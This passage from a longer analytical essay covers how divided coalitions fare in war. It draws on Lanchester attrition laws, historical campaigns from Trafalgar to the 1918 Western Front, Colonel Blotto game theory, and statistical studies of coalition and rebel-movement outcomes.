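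Kress, Lin and MacKay had the war in Syria in mind. They cautiously speculated that it would continue towards mutual annihilation unless the parties reached an agreement or an outside power made one of them dominant, and they thought Russian support might make the Assad government dominant. The government regained much of the country with Russian help, but rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Outside support can apparently make a side dominant only while it lasts. The model also leaves out large-scale recruitment and soldiers who stop fighting.

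### Testing the laws on land battles

In 1995 Jerome Bracken proposed a general formula in which a side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers raised to a power p, multiplied by its own numbers raised to a power q. Fighting strength then grows with numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. This attrition exponent is 2 under the square law, 1 under the linear law, and 0 under the logarithmic law, where a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

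The best-known support for the square law comes from J. H. Engel's 1954 analysis of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, Stymfal (2022) refitted the battle data with modern computers and got an exponent of 2.05. In the fitted square law, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American attacker. Because the law multiplies individual effectiveness by the square of numbers, the 21,500 defenders were a match for about 48,000 attackers, but the Americans landed 73,000.

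However, only the Americans' daily losses are known. For the Japanese, Stymfal had little more than the starting number and the knowledge that almost nobody was left at the end, so a wide range of formulas fitted nearly as well. Iwo Jima also matched Lanchester's assumptions unusually closely, because the defenders fought to the death on a small island, there were no major manoeuvres, and the attacker and defender never switched roles.

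Records of the battle of Kursk in 1943 give daily figures for both armies. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report how well the three laws fitted the figures for troops who were actually fighting. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The rows are not comparable because the Iwo Jima figures describe how many Americans remained each day, which changes slowly and is easy to fit.

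| Battle | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Kursk | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, also found that the linear law fitted best. The fit was considerably worse when the data included units that were not fighting. Splitting the battle into four phases raised R² to about 0.8 for all three laws, but using the average losses in each phase did just as well, so the laws explained little beyond the differences between phases.

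Pincombe and colleagues compared the ratio of the two sides' losses with the ratio of their numbers. Under the square law, the Soviet share of the losses should have fallen on days when the Soviets had relatively more troops, but it rose. One suggested reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. They also found that on most days the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, contrary to the laws' assumption that more soldiers fire more.

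Bracken's analysis of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 favoured the linear law, but it covered only ten days. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes concluded in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) that none of the three laws fitted either battle particularly well or fitted consistently better than the others. The Dupuy Institute, which helped build the Kursk database, says that the equations failed.

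Comparisons across many battles also tend to give exponents below 2. Osipov, who worked from older battles, proposed an exponent of 3/2 for the larger ones. A later analysis by Dean Hartley, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of only 0.7. Such comparisons must assume that the armies differed in little except size.

### Aircraft, missiles and drones

Lanchester expected the square law to apply to air combat, where many aircraft can attack one from all directions. Horwood, MacKay and Price, in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested this and rejected it. They estimated a separate exponent for each side:

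| Campaign | Attacker's exponent | Defender's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of Britain, 1940 | 1.3 (Germany) | 0.8 (Britain) |
| Pacific air war, 1942–45 | 1.3 (United States) | 0.9 (Japan) |

Massing aircraft helped the attackers slightly but did not help the defenders. This finding is relevant to a dispute in the Royal Air Force during the Battle of Britain over whether fighters should gather in "Big Wings" before engaging. A Big Wing took time to assemble and was easy to see. One or two squadrons could attack sooner and break up a bomber formation while giving the German escorts few targets.

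The Battle of Britain estimates are sensitive to bad data. When Horwood and colleagues used British pilots' claims of German aircraft shot down instead of actual German losses, the British exponent rose from 0.8 to 1.5. Pilots overclaimed most on days of heavy fighting, which made large numbers of aircraft look more effective than they were.

Daily totals also mix many separate fights, which pushes the estimated exponents towards 1. The Vietnam data avoid this problem because they record 239 individual encounters. American losses in these encounters were not significantly related to either side's numbers. But North Vietnamese losses to American F-4 fighters rose with the numbers on both sides, so the North Vietnamese did better to send up a few aircraft at a time.

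Despite these results, a divided coalition may still be worse off than a unified one. The British squadrons were dispersed, but they had a common command that could decide when and where each one attacked. Separate air forces might each have left some raids for the others to fight.

Dividing a force may be a greater disadvantage in missile warfare than the square law implies. In salvo models, which Wayne Hughes developed for warships, both sides fire at once and each shoots down some of the incoming missiles. Kress, Lin and MacKay note that there may be no losses if both defences are strong enough. Suppose each ship fires two accurate missiles and can stop one, and a single hit sinks it. Two fleets of ten destroy each other. If one fleet instead arrives as two successive groups of five, the united fleet stops all ten missiles from each group and sinks both groups without losing a ship, whereas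 it would lose about three under the square law.

Horwood and colleagues speculate that drones could help an outnumbered defender, because they can patrol for a long time and disrupt an attack without having to destroy the attacking force. Drones that share targets might also make it easier to concentrate aimed fire, which would bring the fighting closer to the square law.

### How the exponent changes the cost of division

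If the attrition exponent is a, an attacker needs n^(1/a) times the strength of one part to match n equal parts in turn. When the two sides have different exponents, a is the divided side's own. The resulting coordination losses are:

| Exponent | Two parts | Ten parts | A hundred parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 54% | 78% |
| 1.3 | 15% | 41% | 65% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

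An equally skilled force a tenth of the coalition's size can match it only if the coalition has split into 100 equal parts when the exponent is 2, 1,000 when it is 1.5 and more than 20,000 when it is 1.3. With an exponent below 1, division would help the coalition. Most of the fitted exponents lie between 0.7 and 1.5, so the square-root rule is better treated as a bad case for a divided coalition than as a typical one.

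The fitted exponents may still understate the danger to an isolated ally. The Dupuy Institute, discussing this research, points out that large battles consist of many smaller fights. If commanders on both sides send reinforcements wherever the fighting is heavy, few units will face the enemy's whole force, and the battle as a whole may look linear. But an ally that nobody reinforces could face that whole force alone. None of the tests described here measured what happens when one army fights several separate armies in turn.

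A lower exponent also makes quality more valuable. Suppose a coalition has 100 soldiers and an attacker's soldiers are each ten times as effective. Under the linear law, the attacker needs ten soldiers to match the coalition, whether or not its members fight together. Under the square law, the attacker needs 32 if they are united but only about three if it can fight them one at a time. A small, highly skilled force therefore does best to avoid a united coalition's aimed fire and seek open battle with members who are alone.

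## Defeating divided opponents one at a time

An attacker who wants to beat the members of a coalition separately has to defeat each one before the others arrive. Suppose three allied armies stand at the corners of a triangle with sides of 100 kilometres, and their enemy stands in the middle, about 58 kilometres from each. All four armies march 20 kilometres a day. If the enemy moves against one army and the other two set out at once to help, the enemy arrives after about three days and the other two after five, which leaves the enemy about two days to win.

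Military writers call this advantage interior lines, meaning that a force can reach each of its opponents sooner than they can reach each other. Speed and information add to the advantage. An enemy that marched 30 kilometres a day would have three days, and it would gain another day for each day the allies failed to notice its move or argued about whether to help. If the allies never help each other, the enemy needs neither speed nor a central position. But the advantage shrinks as the allies close in. If the sides of the triangle were 25 kilometres long, the enemy would have only half a day.

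### Two out of three can be enough

Suppose a force of 6 faces three armies of 3, all equally skilled, and fighting strength follows the square law. The force loses to all three together because 9² is more than twice 6². If it fights them one at a time, each battle reduces the square of its numbers by 9, from 36 to 27, 18 and then 9, so it wins with 3 left.

If just two of the armies join, they are as strong as the attacker, so the two sides destroy each other and the third army survives untouched. Attacking the lone army first doesn't help, because the attacker then has only 5.2 left to fight the pair. If the second army arrives after the first battle has started and the attacker stays to fight, the coalition still wins as long as the first army has not yet lost half its soldiers.

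A coalition can therefore be safe even if some members never cooperate. The example also favours the attacker, who can beat the three armies in turn only if the attrition exponent is above about 1.6, and most exponents fitted to real battles are lower.

### Nelson's plan for Trafalgar

A fleet can also divide a united enemy. Before the battle of Trafalgar in October 1805, the British admiral Horatio Nelson expected to lead 40 ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. He planned to cut through the enemy's line rather than follow the custom of fighting in parallel lines. Two columns of 16 ships would attack the rear half, while 8 ships delayed the front half, which would need a long time to turn round and help.

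Lanchester compared the two methods under the square law:

| Method | British strength | French and Spanish strength | Winner's remaining ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | 40² = 1,600 | 46² = 2,116 | 23 French and Spanish |
| Nelson's plan | 32² + 8² = 1,088 | 23² + 23² = 1,058 | 5 or 6 British |

Lanchester thought the fit with the theory was remarkable. Splitting a fleet in two weakens it most when the parts are equal, and 32 ships is almost exactly the number needed to beat two groups of 23 in turn.

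On the day, 27 British ships attacked 33 enemy ships in two columns instead of the planned three. The wind was so light that the front of the enemy's line could not get back in time. If that kept half the enemy's ships out of the main fight, then by the same arithmetic the British would have beaten both halves in turn and had about 14 ships left. If they had set aside a fifth of their ships to delay the front half, as in the original plan, they would have narrowly lost.

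At Trafalgar, the British captured or destroyed more than half of the enemy fleet without losing a ship, although Nelson died in the battle. The square law cannot explain such a one-sided result, and Lanchester himself credited the British with better seamanship and gunnery. The French admiral, Villeneuve, had told his staff that Nelson would try to break the line and overpower the rear, so surprise does not explain the result either.

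### Italy, 1796

In April 1796 Napoleon Bonaparte led roughly 40,000 French soldiers from the Italian coast against about 50,000 Austrians and Piedmontese. The Austrians had to protect Milan and their line of retreat led east towards it, while the Piedmontese had to protect Turin, to the north, and their line of retreat led there. Napoleon attacked near the point where the two armies met, beat the Austrians at Montenotte and Dego, and then turned most of his army against the Piedmontese. Piedmont signed an armistice on 28 April, 16 days after the battle of Montenotte.

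By the square law, 40,000 soldiers would lose to 50,000 but beat two armies of 25,000 in turn, with about 19,000 left. Napoleon's real campaign was much less bloody. He succeeded without destroying either army, because each defeat pushed the allies further apart until one government gave up. An attrition model leaves out the possibility that an ally quits before its army is destroyed.

An enemy can also defeat the armies of a single state one at a time. Lanchester gives two examples from 1796. Napoleon beat two Austrian armies near Verona before they could join, and Archduke Charles of Austria beat two French armies in Germany.

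### The Trachenberg plan, 1813

After Napoleon's disastrous invasion of Russia, the Russians and Prussians formed a new coalition against him. In May 1813 he threatened Berlin, the Prussian capital, hoping that the Prussians would separate from the Russians to defend it and that he could then destroy each army in turn. Most of the allied army stayed together, but he still beat it at Bautzen.

Austria joined the coalition that August. According to *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*, the allies now had three armies around the French, with 220,000 soldiers in Bohemia, 105,000 in Silesia and 140,000 in northern Germany. Turner (2003) estimates in *Complexity in Coalition Operations* that they had 570,000 soldiers in all, against Napoleon's 442,000. Napoleon had interior lines but could command only one army in person.

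The allies countered with the plan they had agreed at Trachenberg in July. If Napoleon marched against one army, that army would retreat and draw him after it, while the other two attacked his flanks and supply lines. Each army contained troops from several countries, partly to stop any government from putting its own interests first.

When Napoleon attacked the Silesian army on 21 August, it retreated for four days. The Bohemian army meanwhile advanced on Dresden, his main base, and he had to hurry back. The main battles of the next two weeks went as follows:

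| Battle | French commander | French losses | Allied losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Großbeeren | Oudinot | over 3,000 | over 1,000 |
| Katzbach, with the French retreat | Macdonald | 30,000 | under 1,000 in the battle |
| Dresden | Napoleon | 10,000 | 38,000 |
| Kulm | Vandamme | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| Dennewitz | Ney | 21,500 | 9,700 |

The allies lost only at Dresden, where they broke their own rule against fighting Napoleon in person. Turner describes the monarchs arguing about whether to call off the attack once they learned that he had arrived. The Austrian commander, Prince Schwarzenberg, agreed to stop it, but it had already begun. He later complained of being surrounded by "weaklings, fools of all kinds".

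The coalition succeeded without anything like a unified command, perhaps partly because the rule was simple. To follow it, an army mainly had to know where Napoleon was. The French depended more on messages, and they suffered badly when one failed to arrive. Ney marched towards Dennewitz expecting to meet Napoleon, unaware that he had changed his plans, and found two Prussian corps instead.

In October the armies converged on Leipzig, where, by Turner's figures, 365,000 allied soldiers defeated 195,000 French. With his enemies so close together, Napoleon's central position now exposed him to attack from several sides at once.

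The plan's main purpose was to wear the French down until the allies could safely fight a decisive battle, so Turner warns against summarising it as avoiding Napoleon and beating his marshals. It suited a coalition with larger reserves and room to retreat, and one without them might not be able to copy it. Napoleon also made the plan easier to carry out. *Napoleon's Gamble in North Germany 1813* argues that he weakened himself by repeatedly sending large forces under poor commanders to take Berlin.

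### Colonel Blotto games

Napoleon had to decide how many soldiers to leave on each front without knowing where the allies would attack. Game theorists study such decisions with Colonel Blotto games, in which two players simultaneously divide fixed forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) trace the game to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. The economist Brian Roberson solved it 85 years later, in 2006, for players with unequal forces and three or more equally valuable battlefields.

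The game is hard to solve because an opponent who can predict a plan can beat it. Suppose each side has six units to divide among three battlefields. A 3–3–0 split wins two battlefields against 2–2–2, 4–1–1 wins two against 3–3–0, and 2–2–2 wins two against 4–1–1. Players therefore have to randomise.

If there are many battlefields and one side has half the other's force, the weaker side does best to abandon a random half of them and fight for the rest on equal terms. It wins half of those, or a quarter of the total. With a tenth of the other's force, it wins 5 per cent of all the battlefields.

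### When a gift to an ally helps the giver

Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, add a second opponent. One player fights two opponents on separate sets of battlefields and divides its force between them. Each opponent gains directly only from winning its own battlefields. Before the first player divides its force, one opponent may openly give resources to the other.

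Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, use an example in which, after scaling, the enemy has 100 units and the allies have 50 and 150. The weaker ally's battlefields are worth 100 and the stronger ally's 120. Their formulas give these results if the stronger ally gives away 40 units:

| | No gift | Gift of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's force against the weaker ally | 79 | 91 |
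| Enemy's force against the stronger ally | 21 | 9 |
| Weaker ally's expected winnings | 32 | 50 |
| Stronger ally's expected winnings | 112 | 115 |
| Enemy's expected winnings | 77 | 55 |

Both allies gain from the gift. Without it, the enemy so outnumbers the weaker ally that sending more soldiers against that ally would gain the enemy little. The gift makes the weaker ally's battlefields harder to win, so extra soldiers make more difference there, and the enemy moves soldiers to them from its fight with the stronger ally. In this example, a single commander of both allies would transfer almost the same amount, 41 units. Two selfish allies can thus avoid nearly all of the loss caused by their division, although Kovenock and Roberson show that this is possible only for some combinations of forces and prizes.

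The enemy must see the gift and be able to respond. If the enemy has already divided its force, the giver only weakens itself. Enough of the gift must also arrive. Shah and colleagues show that the allies in this example cannot both gain if half is lost on the way, and by their formula the minimum that must arrive is about 51 per cent. *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2023) finds that if allies can exchange battlefields as well as resources, a deal can benefit both in almost every case.

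Kovenock and Roberson suggest that the model may explain American aid to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which they put at $9–11 billion over four years. But the United States also had its own reasons to want Germany defeated, so the older theory of alliances, in which each ally benefits from the others' efforts, could also explain the aid.

An ally can also divert the enemy at its partner's expense. Paarporn and Marden report that a player sometimes gains by surrendering some of its battlefields, though never by discarding resources. Suppose the enemy has 100 units, a strong ally has 50 to defend battlefields worth 100, and a weak ally has 10 to defend battlefields worth 6. The enemy sends about 9 units against the weak ally, which can expect to keep battlefields worth 3.4. If the weak ally surrenders battlefields worth 1, the enemy no longer finds the rest worth attacking, and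 the weak ally keeps all 5. The strong ally then faces the enemy's whole force, and the value it can expect to keep falls from 27.4 to 25.

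## How coalitions of states have fared in war

Most models of divided sides predict that a coalition will use less of its strength than a single state would. Yet Morey (2016), in *Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars*, found that coalitions were more likely to win wars between 1816 and 2007 than states fighting alone. Both can be true because a coalition may waste a lot of its strength and still have more left than its enemy. Measuring the waste requires comparing coalitions with single states of equal total strength, which is hard to do.

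### Wars since 1816

Coalitions may explain why democracies tend to win their wars. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, 2015) studied wars and lesser military disputes from 1816 to 2000. It found that democracies fight in larger coalitions, and that states in larger coalitions are more likely to win major contests. Coalition size accounted for most of the democracies' advantage, and for all of it in some versions of the analysis. But partners bring soldiers and money, so this result could come from greater strength alone, and it doesn't show whether a coalition fights as well as one state with the same resources would.

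Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, comes closer to that comparison. The sample is 188 sides in interstate wars since 1816, with the world wars split by theatre. Morey adds up the members' scores on a standard index of national power and controls for the ratio between the two sides' totals, who attacked first, and the number of states and democracies on each side.

An earlier version of Morey's *Centralized command and coalition victory* (2020) counts states as a coalition only if they made a joint military plan. Under independent commands, each state carries out its part of the plan with its own forces. A joint command is a committee of commanders, and a unified command gives one person operational control. The predicted chance of victory is 21 per cent without a coalition, 33 per cent with independent commands, 49 per cent with a joint command and 63 per cent with a unified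 one. The published version also concludes that the odds of victory rise as states surrender more control.

These percentages hold the number of states constant, although every coalition has at least two. In the same regression, each additional democracy raises a side's odds of victory by 38 per cent, and each additional non-democracy lowers them by 37 per cent. The table applies the 2018 coefficients to coalitions of non-democracies. It assumes a war in which a single non-democracy as strong as the whole coalition would have an even chance of winning.

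| Members | Independent commands | Joint command | Unified command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 71% | 83% |
| 3 | 44% | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 24% | 38% | 54% |

On these estimates, three non-democracies that share only a plan do worse than a single state with their combined strength. Five non-democracies need a unified command to do as well as a single state with their combined strength.

The estimates are very uncertain. Only three coalitions in the sample had independent commands: the one that fought the First Balkan War and the Arab coalitions that fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. The difference between a unified command and no coalition is statistically significant, but the differences between one type of command and the next are not. The index of power also predicts victory poorly. A side twice as strong as its enemy has only 7 per cent better odds of winning than a side that is as strong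 as its enemy, and this effect is not significant. Morey suggests that many states fight too far from home to use all their power. If the index misses much of what makes a side strong, coalitions and single states may still differ in strength after controlling for it.

Morey's classification may also make unified command look more effective than it is. With one exception, Morey classifies each coalition by the highest level of integration it reached during the war, so the Western Allies of 1914–18 count as unified although they had a single commander only in the last year. A coalition that loses quickly has no time to unify. Morey also treats seven sides whose members fought the same enemy without a joint plan, including the Arab states in 1967, as having no coalition, which puts the least coordinated groups in the baseline for measuring the benefit of coalitions.

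### Battles since 1900

*Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2022) uses data on 492 major battles in 62 wars between 1900 and 2003. Coalitions that fought side by side won almost 54 per cent of their battles, compared with 45 per cent for armies without partners.

Much of this advantage seems to come from American participation. Coalitions with American forces supplied 58 per cent of the troops in their battles on average, while other coalitions supplied about half. Without the American cases, coalitions in this dataset won slightly less often than armies fighting alone, though the difference was not significant. It is therefore hard to detect whether belonging to different states helps or hurts troops once they are on the battlefield.

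Preliminary results for 130 battles in the two world wars suggest that the effect depends on the type of government. In *Better Together Or Alone* (2018), Cappella Zielinski, Grauer and Poast report these results:

| | Alone | In coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies won | 65% of 52 cases | 64% of 28 cases |
| Non-democracies won | 30% of 154 cases | 50% of 18 cases |

They argue that democracies already fight well alone, so partners add little, and that democracies also form larger and less efficient coalitions. The gain for non-democracies falls just short of statistical significance. It also conflicts with Morey's finding that additional non-democracies weaken a side, although a state's chance of winning a battle can differ from its chance of winning a war.

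### Command, planning, experience and trust

A single commander can decide faster than a committee. Morey notes that the allies in the Crimean War had to negotiate before every move, which delayed them and left them without a clear plan. A single commander can also send one member's reserves to another member's front, so an enemy who attacks part of the coalition soon faces more of it. And a commander can overrule a member's private aims. In the Second World War, Dwight Eisenhower refused to divert landing craft from the invasion of France to the Balkans, where Churchill wanted to keep the Soviet Union from gaining control after the war.

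A common plan can achieve some of this without a common commander, as it did for the allies against Napoleon in 1813. In 1948 the Arab states planned to attack Israel from several directions at once, which would have prevented the Israelis from reinforcing every sector. The plan broke down before the fighting began, and the coalition had no command that could make a new one. Israel faced a series of separate attacks and could then attack the armies one at a time.

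Unified command doesn't suit every coalition. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2020), in *Organizing for performance*, argue that a command structure has to fit what each partner contributes, using large and small contingents efficiently while discouraging members from leaving the work to others. Mahoney (2023), in *How Friends Fight*, followed coalition commands day by day on each front in wars from 1900 to 2003. Formal command institutions improved strategy when members had similar bargaining power but hampered it in other coalitions. Mahoney argues that this happened because these institutions give members credible information, which solves some bargaining problems and worsens others.

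Even a supreme commander may have troops whose governments do not allow them to do what is needed. During the Kosovo war in 1999, several governments would not let their aircraft fly missions that carried a high risk of killing civilians. In Afghanistan, NATO members could stay out of operations or restrict how the alliance used their soldiers. According to *NATO at War* (2014), these restrictions, along with limits on troops and shortages of equipment, eased the pressure on insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009.

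Fighting together may help partners find out which arrangements work. In the data on 492 battles, coalitions with at least two members who had recently fought together won nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for other coalitions. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer found a similar advantage whether coalitions outnumbered their enemy or were outnumbered, so larger armies alone don't explain it. The exceptions were coalitions with American forces and all-democratic coalitions, which did well with or without this experience. But partners who win their first battle are probably more likely to fight a second one together, so experience may partly reflect earlier success.

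Distrust keeps some troops out of the fight. During the War of the Pacific, Bolivia's President Daza withdrew his best forces because he feared a coup if he lost them. When Hungary and Romania joined the German invasion of the Soviet Union, Germany had to keep their armies apart. A Hungarian commander once threatened to turn and form a battle line against a Romanian unit that had moved in behind him. Morey suggests that such rivals can still fight on the same side if they both trust the coalition's leading member.

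### Why win rates can mislead

States choose which wars to join, so win rates alone don't show whether partners help. Suppose partners make no difference to the result, and that half of all wars are easy, with an 80 per cent chance of victory, while half are hard, with a 20 per cent chance. If partners join all the easy wars and none of the hard ones, coalitions will win 80 per cent of the time and single states 20 per cent. If they instead join only the hard wars, where states most need help, the figures will be reversed.

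Evidence suggests that states prefer easy wars. Ruggiero (2023), in *What Makes a World War*, modelled decisions to attack and to join using 2,436 disputes from 1816 to 2014. As power became more unequal, countries on the stronger side became more willing to fight. This preference would make coalitions look more effective than they are. Ruggiero adds that states may also be willing to join the weaker side, but that attackers avoid starting wars in which this would happen. Lists of wars therefore leave out the successes of coalitions strong enough to deter an attack.

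Morey's 2016 article reports that coalitions still have an advantage after corrections for selection and reverse causation. The later work on command structures controls for which side attacked and for relative power, but not for why some coalitions unify. Graham and colleagues include disputes as well as wars, so their sample is not limited to conflicts that escalated, but partners may still have joined the side that was likely to win. The win rates for battles are simple comparisons without controls.

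Chiba and Johnson (2019) studied how long 255 international crises since the Second World War lasted. The conditions that prolong a crisis may also lead states to form a coalition, so they developed a statistical model that accounts for this. They found that coalitions make crises longer, which they attribute to more complicated bargaining.

### The Western Front before and after Foch

On the Western Front in the First World War, the Allied command changed while the main armies and the enemy stayed the same, so different command arrangements can be compared. In 1914 Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, told Sir John French, who led the British force, that he would never come under an allied general's orders. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, believed he had authority over both armies. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer describe how the resulting negotiations delayed the Allied offensive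 on the Marne and gave the Germans more time to prepare their defences. Sir John French followed Joffre's lead once the battle began, but took back his independence afterwards.

The Allies nevertheless learned to work together. At Ypres that autumn, French and British troops were so mixed up that neither army's generals could issue an order without the other's approval, but they held the line. In 1917 the Allied governments set up a Supreme War Council to agree on strategy. The comparison is therefore between looser and closer cooperation.

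On 21 March 1918 Germany attacked the British near where their line met the French one. The British needed to protect the Channel ports and the French needed to protect Paris, so the two armies risked retreating in different directions, as the Austrians and Piedmontese had in 1796. On 26 March the two governments asked the French general Ferdinand Foch to coordinate their armies, and they soon gave him strategic direction of the whole front.

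Foch could now move reserves across the boundary between the armies. French divisions went to help the British in Flanders in April, and British divisions fought beside the French on the Marne in July. From August, Foch directed a series of Allied offensives along the front, which made it harder for the Germans to concentrate their reserves against any one. Morey credits the unified command with better use of the Allied forces and a swift end to the war, which came in November.

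But some of the improvement had other causes. French reinforcements were already on their way to the British when Foch was appointed, and the German advance was outrunning its supplies. Having one commander did not prevent a German breakthrough on the Aisne in May, when many of the reserves were further north. Germany also lost hundreds of thousands of soldiers in its own attacks that spring and summer, while the American army in France grew from about 300,000 in March to nearly two million by November. Morey accepts that the arrival of the Americans "cannot be discounted".

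Foch's side was also far from unified in the sense used in contest models. The national commanders ran their own battles and could appeal to their governments against his orders. The American commander, John Pershing, lent divisions to the British and French in the emergency, but only after they assured him that he would get them back for a separate American army. The case is good evidence that a common commander helps allies reinforce one another, but much weaker evidence about how much this contributed to victory, because the balance of forces was changing at the same time.

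The timing of unification makes statistical comparisons difficult. The Allies accepted a common commander because they were close to defeat. Win rates will understate the benefit of unifying if other coalitions also unify when they are in trouble, but will overstate it if only coalitions that survive long enough can unify.

### What fraction of its strength does a coalition lose?

None of these studies estimates what share of its combined strength a coalition loses. At most, their results suggest that the loss has usually been smaller than the advantage partners bring.

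One obstacle to estimating coordination losses from these studies is that most of them measure victory, and converting a chance of victory into strength requires knowing how decisive war is. Suppose coalitions with twice their enemy's strength won 60 per cent of their wars. In the ratio form with decisiveness m = 1, a unified side of that strength would win 67 per cent, so the coalitions would have lost 25 per cent of their strength to poor coordination. With m = 2, a unified side would win 80 per cent, and the implied loss would be 39 per cent.

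Morey's regression provides its own estimate of the relation between strength and victory, but the relation is too weak to be useful. Taken literally, it implies that three non-democracies with independent commands would need to be 4.6 times as strong as their enemy to do as well as a single non-democracy that was as strong as its enemy, which is equivalent to losing 78 per cent of their strength. By the same method, a single state would need to be almost 24 times as strong as its enemy to match two non-democracies that had a unified command and were only as strong as theirs. Neither figure is believable. Morey acknowledges that adding up members' power assumes that they contribute all their forces and combine them perfectly, but prefers this to an arbitrary discount.

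The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from battles in the world wars. Cappella Zielinski and colleagues compared the losses that coalitions inflicted with the losses they suffered. The ratio averaged 2.62 for coalitions of two and 1.99 for larger ones, which is 24 per cent lower. However, judging from their percentages, only about ten of the coalitions had three or more members, and these may have faced better opponents or attacked stronger positions. The comparison also covers only coalitions, so it doesn't measure any effectiveness that coalitions of two had already lost by being divided.

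Another approach is to estimate how much effort each member made. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (Kenkel and Ramsay, 2025) does this with a model in which free-riding makes a coalition's power differ from the sum of its members' power. It finds that a country's population and economy matter most for its military effectiveness, and that its type of government matters less. The model includes bargaining before a war, so it also accounts for disputes settled peacefully.

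The data behind such a model record whether disputes escalated and who won, but not how hard each ally tried. An earlier version, *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay 2016), applied the ratio form with m = 1 and linear costs to 2,295 disputes. Under those assumptions, only the member with the highest effectiveness relative to its cost of effort exerts any effort, regardless of the data on the others. An estimate of the loss based on that version would therefore depend heavily on the assumed cost curve.

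Battle records have the opposite limitation, because they count only the troops that arrived and leave out those a free-riding ally kept at home. A coalition that sent half its forces and used them perfectly would appear in these records to be fully effective.

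## How divided rebel movements have fared in civil wars

A rebel movement may consist of dozens of armed groups that keep splitting and merging, whereas each member of a coalition of states usually controls at least one army. *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour 2012) cites an estimate that groups splintered in almost half of all civil wars since 1989.

In most civil wars the divided side is also the weaker one, so a rebel defeat is poor evidence that a small unified side can beat a larger divided one. But civil wars do show how groups treat one another when they share an enemy, their lives are at stake and no court enforces their agreements.

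### What makes a movement fragmented

Bakke and colleagues define fragmentation by the number of organisations in a movement, the strength of the institutions that tie them together, and how evenly they share power. An organisation counts separately if it recognises no higher command. Ten groups under a joint council may therefore be less fragmented than three that ignore each other. Likewise, a movement with one large group and nine tiny ones is less fragmented than a movement with ten equally powerful ones.

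Movements can change a great deal on all three counts. When fighting began in 1988 over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan, the Armenian side had as many as fifty paramilitary groups. In late 1992 a State Defence Committee took control there and absorbed the militias into a regular army. Azerbaijan's leaders never managed to organise their own competing militias, and the Armenians were winning when a ceasefire began in 1994. Bakke and colleagues attribute much of the Armenians' success to their stronger institutions.

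A threat to survival can also unite a movement, but sometimes too late. Jewish resistance groups in occupied Poland were divided along pre-war party lines. They united only in late 1942, after the Germans had deported most of the community, and fought together in the doomed Warsaw Ghetto uprising the following spring.

### Longer wars and more infighting

Civil wars are harder to end when more parties must consent to a settlement. David Cunningham calls these parties "veto players" in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006). When there are more of them, fewer agreements suit everyone, each party knows less about the others' strength, and each has a reason to hold out for better terms. Alliances may also shift during the talks, as Christia found in Afghanistan and Bosnia.

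In *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham, 2012), a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. If each veto player independently had a 60 per cent chance of accepting a given settlement, two would both accept it 36 per cent of the time, but four would all accept it only 13 per cent of the time. Cunningham's *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, which covers more than 200 wars, also finds that wars with more veto players kill more people and are followed by shorter periods of peace.

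However, veto players can include foreign states as well as rebels. A long war is also not necessarily bad for the rebels, since a weak movement that avoids defeat for thirteen years may have done well.

Rebel groups compete with each other for recruits, money and leadership of their movement. Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*, counted the factions in a sample of self-determination movements from 1960 to 2008. Movements with more factions had more infighting, more attacks on civilians of their own ethnic group and more violence against the state. The arrival of a new faction also prompted the existing ones to become more violent.

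A model of free-riding alone would not predict this last result. Each faction has an additional reason to attack the state, because doing so may draw supporters away from its rivals. But these attacks may be badly timed or aimed at the wrong targets, so more violence does not necessarily bring the movement closer to winning.

### How groups in the Congo responded to one another

To measure free-riding among armed groups, researchers have to separate a group's response to its allies from its response to events that affect them all. König, Rohner and colleagues (2017), in *Networks in Conflict*, tried to do this for the Second Congo War, which began in 1998 and officially ended in 2003, although fighting continued. They used data on 4,676 violent events from 1998 to 2010, involving 80 armed groups. On average, each group had 2.4 allies and about three enemies.

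In their model, each group decides how hard to fight, and its strength is

its own fighting + β × its allies' fighting − γ × its enemies' fighting.

A group's share of the territory and resources is its strength divided by the total strength of all the groups. If β is positive, a group fights less when its allies fight more, because their fighting can replace some of its own. If γ is positive, the group has to fight more when its enemies do.

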